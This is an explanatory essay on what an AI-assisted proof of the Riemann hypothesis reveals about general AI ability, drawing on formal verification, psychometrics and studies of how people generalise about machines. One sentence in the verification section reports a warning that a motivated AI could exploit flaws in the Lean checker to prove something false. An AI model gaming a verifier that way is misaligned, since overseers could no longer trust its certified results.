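# What success on one prestigious intellectual task says about an AI system's general ability

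## Why one achievement is read as a sign of general ability

Since the 1950s people have judged progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely by single feats, such as winning at chess or passing a hard examination. A flagship task is a prestigious task whose solution many people take as a sign of intelligence. General ability is competence across many kinds of task, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. People have long asked how far success at a flagship task is evidence of general ability. The question arose most recently with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's language model. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text,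 including computer code and mathematical arguments.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gave two readings of the event. Perhaps AI is now close to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people in nearly every field. Or perhaps the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis do not extend much past abstract domains like mathematics and code, and the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, made the fairly narrow claim that AI is superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thought that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest of their mental endeavours. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people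 wondered whether superintelligence had begun.

The Riemann hypothesis was associated with powerful AI before any machine came near a proof. Williams recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do so. The story assumes that the machine is enormously powerful, and the proof is just the task it is given.

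### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The proof is not in doubt. An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument in prose, which other mathematicians read and try to fault, often for months. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with fixed rules, so that a computer can check it. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for such proofs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's kernel, a small trusted component, must accept every proof. Since any program may have a bug, Lean's developers also advise people to export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers.

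A checker cannot confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people had in mind. The certificate in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, therefore also covers a comparison between Alpöge's theorem and the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. All this establishes that the hypothesis is true. It does not show how much of the discovery was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's, and it has no bearing on what else Claude can do.

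### The inference in steps

The move from the proof to a verdict on the system's general ability usually goes by too quickly to notice. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is extremely hard for people.
2. People who can do something that hard are able in other ways as well.
3. An AI system did it.
4. Abilities that go together in people also go together in the system.
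5. So the system is able in other ways as well.

Concluding from one achievement that an AI system has general ability requires assuming that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. People rarely state this assumption.

The task is almost certainly hard for people, given 167 years of failure. The record shows whether an AI system did it and with how much help. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, studies whether people who manage such things are able in other ways. The premise about machines needs the most work. It depends on whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, on how the developers built the system, and on whether scores on different tests rise together across AI systems. Anyone with access to the system can test the conclusion directly by setting other tasks.

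Psychometricians usually state their findings as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across a group. To calculate it, one measures how far each person is above or below average on both tests in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), multiplies each person's two results, and averages the products. At 1, all the scores lie on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. At 0.5, the best straight-line guess for a person two standard deviations above average on one test is one standard deviation above average on the other. A correlation describes only the group in which it was measured, so a correlation between skill at mathematics and skill at planning among people does not establish that the two go together in machines.

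Some people reach the same conclusion from what the task requires rather than from human abilities. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. If so, whoever finds a proof must be able to invent such things. This argument has the merit of not assuming that machines resemble people. But the people who judge what a task requires know only the human ways of attempting it. Even if they are right, a proof would show inventiveness in mathematics, which is still some way short of general ability.

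### Chess in 1958

The classic statement of the argument from what a task requires is in a 1958 paper on chess programs by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were among the founders of AI research and had written a chess program themselves. They wrote that if one could build a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

Chess was a reasonable choice of test at the time. "Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity" (1958) points out that the game leaves nothing to chance, and that it is too complex for either player to understand completely but open enough to analysis that each can hope to out-think the other. Two centuries of intensive study had not exhausted it. Western societies also traditionally saw chess as the epitome of intellectual skill, according to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's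 that proposed computer chess as a general yardstick for AI. The article adds that tournament players had come to be rated numerically, so a program's progress could be measured on the same scale.

Choosing a single task also suited the way the field worked. Newell (1983) observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that AI proceeds largely by tackling one task after another, crudely at first and then better, and that one could write its history as a geography of the tasks that programs had mastered. He distinguished these tasks from the functions that any sizeable intellectual task requires, such as recognition, problem-solving methods and the acquisition of knowledge. Chess mattered to AI researchers because it seemed that nobody could succeed at it without making progress on those functions.

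Simon, and later John McCarthy, another founder of the field, called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that Thomas Morgan used in genetics. Geneticists could learn about other animals from fruit flies because inheritance works in much the same way in all of them. Researchers could learn about general intelligence from a strong chess machine only if it worked in much the same way as a strong human player, or at least used methods that work on other tasks. In 1957, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted a computer world champion within ten years. A computer first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997, and it could do very little besides play chess.

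### How people generalise about machines

People continued to infer general ability from a single achievement even after the chess machines, and experiments on what people expect of AI help to explain why. One cause is anthropomorphism, the habit of projecting human qualities onto other things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* lists a system's ability to do tasks that people usually do as one trigger.

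The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned the idea into a formal model. Suppose that an agent's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. An observer who sees a success should multiply the odds that the agent is strong rather than weak by the ratio

P(success | strong, difficulty) / P(success | weak, difficulty).

Under the model's assumptions, the ratio of strong candidates' success rate to weak candidates' grows with difficulty. In an invented example, if strong candidates solve an easy problem 99% of the time and weak ones 90%, a success multiplies the odds that a candidate is strong by only 1.1. If they solve a hard problem 50% and 1% of the time, a success multiplies those odds by 50. This reasoning is sound for people, and designers of standardised tests use similar models. But observers make an error when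 they apply the same formula to a machine using the problem's difficulty for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

One study used 414 school mathematics problems and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was not correlated with how hard people found it. Participants who had to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, and they raised their expectations more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one. ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and the correlation may well be different for current systems, but that would not change the finding that people relied on human difficulty even when it did not predict the model's success.

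In a further experiment, participants could see results over 60 rounds before deciding where to use the AI. The best policy was to use it only on problems that are hard for people, where it succeeded 66% of the time and people succeeded 23% of the time. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box. The same human projection that leads people to hail a system for proving a theorem also leads them to dismiss one as stupid when it fails at something easy, such as counting the letters in a word.

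In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 participants answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen human and AI partners that were about equally accurate on each topic. Participants still expected the AI's abilities across the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even when they had seen its true scores throughout. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias.

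People also carry expectations about an AI from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points more accurate they thought it was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of expectations between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because if abilities correlate across AI systems, some carry-over is sensible, though it is hard to know how much.

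People generalise only between some tasks, however. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and said whether it changed their view of how the model would do on another. For most pairs of questions picked at random from the 79 tasks, people's views did not change. None of these experiments used a success nearly as famous as the Riemann proof, and Dreyfuss and Raux varied difficulty only within mathematics. The experiments therefore do not show that one very hard success raises expectations in an unrelated field, though it would be surprising if it never did.

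Broad labels probably encourage people to read one achievement as a sign of general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems, and its name is often broader than its contents. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, collects headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which journalists wrote about high scores on particular benchmarks. On many of those benchmarks, a program could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the skill the benchmark was named after. A formal proof doesn't allow that kind of shortcut, but "the hardest of mental endeavours" is still a much broader label than "a proof of this theorem".

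### Three claims in one

Much of the disagreement over the Riemann proof is misunderstanding, because people conflate three claims: that the system is broadly able now, that the method that produced the proof will soon work elsewhere, and that progress is faster than people had thought. Each claim could be true while the other two are false, and each calls for different evidence.

The inference in steps leads, if anywhere, to the claim that one particular system has broad ability now. Trying the system on many other tasks would test that claim, but Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge used an unreleased model, so the public cannot set it other work. Guessing from neighbouring tasks is risky even within one subject. Vafa and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus.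 Hardly anyone has that pattern of abilities, so a user who sees the model's answers in multivariable calculus will trust it with single-variable calculus too.

The claim about the method concerns how developers make such systems, mainly through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best on checkable tasks, where a program can verify the result quickly and reliably, as Lean does with a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. His alarm does not depend on the present system being broadly able. He compared the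 event to a company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is too weak for a weapon but worrying because the same process line may enrich it further.

The key words are "definitely test". Much valuable work is open-ended. Its quality depends on judgement or becomes clear only slowly, so a scoring rule is hard to write. Laboratory science falls in between, because experiments do test ideas, but slowly and with noisy results. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), a neuroscientist's reaction to the proof, starts from this difference between mathematical proof and empirical evidence.

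The event is direct evidence for the claim about pace, because people had put dates and odds on record. As late as 12 August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, according to Williams, and a panel of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium prize problems, which include Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users there do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. These forecasts were badly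 wrong, but they were about mathematics, so they don't show whether the same people were also wrong about AI in fields such as medicine or management.

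## Establishing what the system achieved

Inferring Claude's general ability from the Riemann proof assumes that an AI system produced the proof. That is loosely true but hard to state exactly. A model might have written the whole proof after a single request, or it might have worked out the details for an expert who already had the main ideas. People would say in both cases that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the two cases would be very different evidence about the model.

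### What to ask about any result

Readers can learn most of what matters about a result by asking which system produced it, how many attempts the system made, how much computing it used, what help people gave, who chose the problem, and who checked the answer.

The system is the exact model, together with its tools and any other models used with it. Companies use one name for many models. For example, customers cannot use the Claude model that proved the Riemann hypothesis. A result is good evidence only about the model that produced it or, if several models were used, about the combination.

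Attempts matter because a low chance of success becomes a high one with enough repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The low success rate hardly matters to someone who wants a formal proof, because a checker rejects the failures. But no program can pick the one good wedding plan out of a hundred, so for that kind of work the user gets a success rate close to 1%. A success after many attempts is therefore weaker evidence about open-ended tasks than about other checkable ones. Similarly, a success that took millions of dollars of computing shows that the system can do the task, but it may do much worse on everyday work, for which nobody will pay as much.

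An AI system's success is weaker evidence of its ability if people helped it. Someone who suggests an approach, or sees that one is hopeless, supplies an ability that the system might lack and that open-ended work often needs most. Help from an expert who has thought about the problem for years weakens that evidence more than encouragement does.

Solving a problem that outsiders named beforehand is better evidence than solving one that the developer announced afterwards, because the developer may have tried many others and reported only the success. Finally, someone with no stake in the answer has to check it, which in mathematics is now the easiest of the six things to establish.

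### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Häggström writes that Alpöge got the proof by judicious and patient prompting. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running news column on mathematics and AI, also reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role over many rounds of work with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), apart from some trivial ones, all lie on one line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge's argument descends from a method Stepanov used on a related problem about curves. In outline, one builds a polynomial that is zero with high multiplicity at every point one wants to count. This means that each zero counts many times, as x = 3 counts twice in (x − 3)². A polynomial can't have more zeros than its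 degree, even counting multiplicity, so if the degree is D and each zero counts m times, there are at most D/m points. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Alpöge's argument imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard construction that carries a highly symmetric function from one setting to another.

Maier says that Alpöge credits this decisive idea to Claude. Alpöge himself is a little more guarded in the passage Mowshowitz quotes. He writes that ideas from a simpler "toy setting" led "us" to examine chains of theta lifts, and that Claude suggested using a chain of about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X. He also says he had put the two of them on course to combine two quite different ideas and guided them to the right counterpart of the toy setting. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

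The timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which Claude compiled, begins on 6 October 2026. As Mowshowitz notes, the first entry is a result from Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers that day, including two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this weaker statement as the claim that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof by mid-October, which they had not managed with other recent AI proofs. By 20 October Alpöge and Claude had chosen the sum over primes that they would try to bound, and they finished on 16 November, 41 days after the first entry.

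Claude had already failed at the problem once, in August. According to Howlett, it tried 650 ideas that did not work, using 60 sub-agents (copies of a model that each take on part of a job) and little human help beyond encouragement. Anthropic describes the related result from that attempt as an unintended by-product of the request to prove the hypothesis. Claude succeeded in November with Alpöge, who had not taken part in August. Comparing the two attempts can't isolate what he added, because OpenAI had published its ideas in between and Alpöge may have used a newer model.

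Nearly everything known about the division of labour comes from one participant, who works for the company that made the model. Maier notes that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that Alpöge calls the cynical reading of the timing false. His open admission that he has not mastered large parts of the argument counts in favour of his account. If the account is right, the model can work through an extremely long technical argument across many branches of number theory and come up with at least some of the important ideas itself. The proof is much weaker evidence that the model could have found the starting point alone.

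The evidence is better on the choice of problem. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concedes that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This seems right, and it rules out the worst kind of selection. But the problem still wasn't chosen at random, since Alpöge returned to it just after a closely related result had appeared.

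### Who checked it, and who can read it

Maier reports that Alpöge released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier for any AI-written Lean proof. They ask if the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians state in words, if Lean can compile the files, if the files really prove that theorem, and if the proof gets through only because of a bug in the kernel.

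Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had most of the verification results by the evening of the announcement. Every file compiled, and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Some checks had not finished, and two older checkers did not run because they did not support one of the proof's definitions, which is different from rejecting the proof. The next day Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same result from a separate run at the University of Waterloo. Two of the checkers behind the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

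Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdicts come from the kernels, and anyone can repeat the runs. Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws in Lean to prove something false. He saw no sign of that here, and pointed out that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while authors had retracted several without one.

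Expert reading is slower and, judging by a recent example, less reliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

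Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet read the whole Riemann proof and explain why it works. His attempts to get a prose version from Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he did not publish. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, also working with Claude, released a far shorter version in Lean. Rubinstein puts it at about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and it passed all his checks as well. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, and their number is a poor measure of how hard the theorem was.

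A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' models, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call the result a proof until people can understand it.

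The missing explanation also matters for judging general ability. Tao had expected a solution to take new ideas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine, thought on a first look that the argument "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Until mathematicians have digested the proof, it's hard to say whether Claude invented something or mainly combined known tools on a scale that no person could manage. Either would be astonishing, but they would be evidence of different abilities.

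### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when an outside force pushes the fluid.

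The announcement set off what De Toffoli and Duede call a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians and AI each contributed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were working on a rival proof, and according to Williams, critics accused OpenAI of bullying them. The two men had collaborated privately for most of a year, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-August they had a breakthrough on simpler fluid equations. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, they announced a stronger result, in which the singularity arises with no outside force. Torres reports that Tao described the write-up as readable but incomplete.

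Another team was already close to solving the problem when OpenAI's model solved it, so the success is somewhat weaker evidence of the model's ability than the problem's reputation would imply. A problem that has been open for decades may be much easier by the time it is solved than its age suggests, because the last missing ideas have started to circulate. The same reasoning applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came six weeks after a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The effect is probably smaller there, because the weaker statement was so far from the full one.

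The case also shows that a computer check can confirm a theorem without checking the reasoning people want to assess. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, but according to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but someone who studies the written proof to judge how the model reasons is studying a different argument, which Lean has not checked.

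These results also differ in cost. According to an article that Williams links to, OpenAI spent millions to solve Navier–Stokes, so that result is poor evidence of what the same model would do for a customer with an ordinary question.

### An exam with a gap in the middle

Neither AI companies nor their critics choose the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The problems are also new, so a model cannot have seen the answers. In 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal.

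Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI models' results at the 2025 Olympiad showed little about progress, because of bad luck with the problems. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates the difficulty of every Olympiad problem, rated the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two others had a problem rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". The models solved the five problems rated 25 or lower and failed the one rated 50.

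Suppose a system solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none above it. It would have scored 35 points whether its limit was 25 or 45, because the exam had no problem rated between the two. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the five solutions therefore showed no ability that existing systems lacked.

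This argument relies on ratings of how hard the problems are for people, and the same problems aren't necessarily hard for machines. In Epoch AI's own evidence, the first problem was the easiest for people, who can see the key step in a picture, yet none of the publicly available models tested by the evaluation project MathArena solved it. The experimental models did, but with paragraphs of algebra in place of one sentence about a triangle. Epoch AI partly answers the objection by going through the problems and the models' proofs one by one, which is more convincing than the ratings alone. It finds that the obvious approach mostly works on the other four solved problems.

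Epoch AI credits the new models with reliability. Each had a single submission per problem and produced five complete proofs without a logical gap. MathArena, by contrast, gave the public models four tries per problem, and for each try a model wrote 32 drafts and picked the best by judging them against each other. Even with 128 drafts per problem, the best public model fully solved only one of the harder problems and earned partial credit on two others. However, a score from a single submission doesn't show whether a company had its model write many drafts privately and submitted the best.

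A perfect score at another Olympiad would be hard to interpret for a different reason, since there would be no failures to indicate the upper limit of the system's ability. It would show that the system can solve problems as hard as the hardest one on that exam. How impressive that is would depend on how hard that problem was and how many drafts the system wrote.

### Four thousand problems

Unlike the other results, OpenAI's release of 6 October comes with a count of the problems on which the model was tried. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the 722 papers into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9.3% of the problems.

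Reports of the release give different totals, partly because they count different things. Häggström writes of 722 manuscripts that each solve an important open problem, but several manuscripts can belong to one group. Williams counts 706 significant results and Quanta Magazine 377. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems would mix papers with problems and give a rate of 18%, nearly double the true figure. Quanta Magazine's total gives 9.4%, so the difference between 372 and 377 has no practical effect on the rate.

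A list of 372 successes doesn't show whether the model tried 400 problems and succeeded on nearly all of them, or tried 40,000 and succeeded on fewer than one in a hundred. Predicting how it will do on the next problem requires the success rate. For a new problem much like the 4,000, the best guess is that the model has slightly less than a one in ten chance of making progress. That rate is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left open, but someone who brings the model a particular problem will usually go away without an answer.

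With 4,000 problems, chance would change the rate by only about one percentage point either way, but which problems were included could change it by far more. If OpenAI left out problems that looked hopeless, the rate for open problems in general is lower. Some of the 372 are only partial progress, so the rate of full solutions is also lower. The rate may also understate the model's ability, because a failure may only mean that the model needed more time or that the statement it was trying to prove is false.

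We would also like to know how many other famous problems people gave the same model, with as much expert help as it had on the Riemann proof. Without that number, the proof shows what the model can do at its best, but not how often it performs that well.

The October release is also the result for which the six questions have the most definite answers. Written up as a short record, it looks like this:

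- Achievement: solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, out of about 4,000 (9.3%), in 722 manuscripts dated 6 October 2026.
- System: a single OpenAI model, unreleased at the time.
- Attempts: for most results, one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.
- Computing: the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, for each result. This is OpenAI's estimate, as reported by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. If the failures took as long, the cost was about 32 hours for each problem with a result.
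- Human help: a simple prompt in almost every case, with no expert guiding the model towards the answer as Alpöge did.
- Choice of problems: OpenAI chose them. Mathematicians had posed them earlier for their own reasons.
- Checking: uneven. Lean has checked some of the proofs, and OpenAI warns that those without a formal version may contain errors.

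## What elite performance predicts about a person

The inference from the Riemann proof to general ability relies on the claim that people who can do something extremely hard tend to be able in other ways too. Psychologists have studied this claim for over a century, and it is true on average. The relationship is stronger between some abilities than others, and it may be weaker among the very best performers.

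### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the founding study in 1904. People disagreed about what intelligence was, so he measured several things with a reasonable claim to the name and looked at how the results related to one another. At a village school in Berkshire he tested how finely 24 children could tell apart tones, weights and shades. He also collected rankings of their cleverness from the teachers and of their common sense from the two oldest children. At a preparatory school for Harrow he tested the pitch discrimination of 33 boys and obtained their examination results in four subjects. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he had a ranking of musical talent as well. These are his correlations from the preparatory school:

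| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Later researchers have found in one set of mental tests after another that, across a population, scores on different tests all correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold. The correlations could have been negative, since studying Latin leaves less time for mathematics, and one might have expected the boys who were best at one to be worse at the other.

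These numbers are rough because there were so few boys, and they allow for many exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from outstanding intellectually. He rightly saw no contradiction, because a correlation describes a tendency across a group.

Spearman's boldest conclusion, that whatever the intelligence rankings had in common was the same thing the sensory tests had in common, has held up less well. Imprecise measurements correlate less than the abilities behind them, so he corrected for the imprecision. In the village school, the intelligence rankings correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sensory tests with each other at 0.25. He divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got a corrected correlation of about 1, from which he drew his conclusion. This calculation is unstable with only 24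 children, and psychologists now recognise a layer of separate abilities that his theory had little room for.

### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Factor analysis is a way of explaining a table of correlations with fewer quantities than there are tests. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

score_i = λ_i g + e_i.

Here g is the person's standing on a factor common to all the tests, and e_i is the part specific to test i, including error. λ_i is the test's factor loading, which in this version is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, the correlation between tests i and j equals λ_i × λ_j. Nobody observes g directly, so the analyst finds the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the table.

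Loadings of about 0.96 for classics, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music fit Spearman's table well. They imply correlations of 0.72 between classics and mathematics (he found 0.70), 0.62 between classics and music (he found 0.63) and 0.49 between mathematics and music (he found 0.51). The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 56% for mathematics and 42% for music.

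Spearman's correlations are somewhat higher than usual. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which summarises the human research before looking for the same pattern in AI systems, puts the usual average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor, which psychologists call g in people, is the single dimension that accounts for most of what the tests share. It typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores. The two ranges are consistent, because if every test had a loading of 0.7 on the factor, every correlation would be 0.49 and the factor would explain 49% of the variance.

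If every test has a loading of 0.7 on g, the best guess for a person who scores four standard deviations above average on one test is that they are 2.8 above average on g but only about 2.0 above on any other single test. An outstanding score on one test is therefore a better guide to someone's overall standing across many tests than to their score on any particular one of the others.

### Broad and narrow abilities

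The general factor leaves half or more of the variance unexplained, and part of that unexplained variance is shared among related tests. Spearman had already seen signs of this. Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated at 0.66, and French prose and French dictation at 0.71, but the Latin papers correlated with the French ones at only 0.59. Papers in the same language therefore shared something beyond what all four had in common.

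The most widely used map of this structure is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after three psychologists whose work it combines. It has three levels, with narrow abilities such as mental rotation at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Ilić and Gignac single out seven broad abilities as the ones that researchers study most:

- fluid reasoning, or solving unfamiliar problems
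- comprehension-knowledge, which includes vocabulary and general information
- short-term memory
- visual processing
- quantitative knowledge
- processing speed, or doing simple mental operations quickly
- reading and writing

Two tests of the same broad ability usually correlate more than tests of different abilities, because both draw on that ability as well as the general factor, g. Someone who proves a major theorem has presumably shown exceptional fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. We can reasonably expect that person to do very well on a new kind of logical puzzle, but less well on a test of how fast they can compare strings of letters.

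The model maps mental tests, most of which take minutes and have right answers. It does not include tasks like planning a wedding or managing a laboratory, and the correlations between tests do not show how well anyone would do at them.

### Putting numbers on the prediction

If two abilities correlate at r, the best guess for a person z standard deviations above average on one is r × z above average on the other. The scores of people with the same z will vary around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

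The table gives results for z = 4, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches. It covers r = 0.5, close to the usual correlation between two mental tests, and r = 0.24, roughly the correlation between chess skill and measures of intelligence. The bottom row is for two uncorrelated abilities.

| Correlation | Best guess | Spread around it | Chance of being above average | Chance of being 2 or more above | Chance of being 4 or more above |
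|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 84% | 14% | 0.09% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.003% |

On an IQ scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, a best guess of 2.0 standard deviations above average is a score of 130, and 0.96 is about 114. Someone with one extraordinary ability is therefore very likely to be above average in others, as is popularly believed, but unlikely to be extraordinary in them. Even at r = 0.5, only one in a hundred such people would be as exceptional on the second ability as on the first.

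The calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line all the way up, that people vary around the line equally at every level, and that scores follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the person comes from the same population as the people who supplied the correlation. These assumptions are reasonable near the middle, where most people are, but hard to check at the top. A random sample of 2,000 people will probably contain nobody four standard deviations above average, so the slope of the line comes almost entirely from people far below a champion's level. Many tests also run out of difficult questions well below that level.

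Choosing z for a famous achievement poses a further problem. The right z is surely high, but it is lower than the rarity of the achievement implies. If only one person in eight billion has proved a theorem, rarity alone would place that person more than six standard deviations above average in mathematical ability. But almost nobody else tried to prove it, and success also depends on training, timing and luck.

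### Intelligence and chess skill

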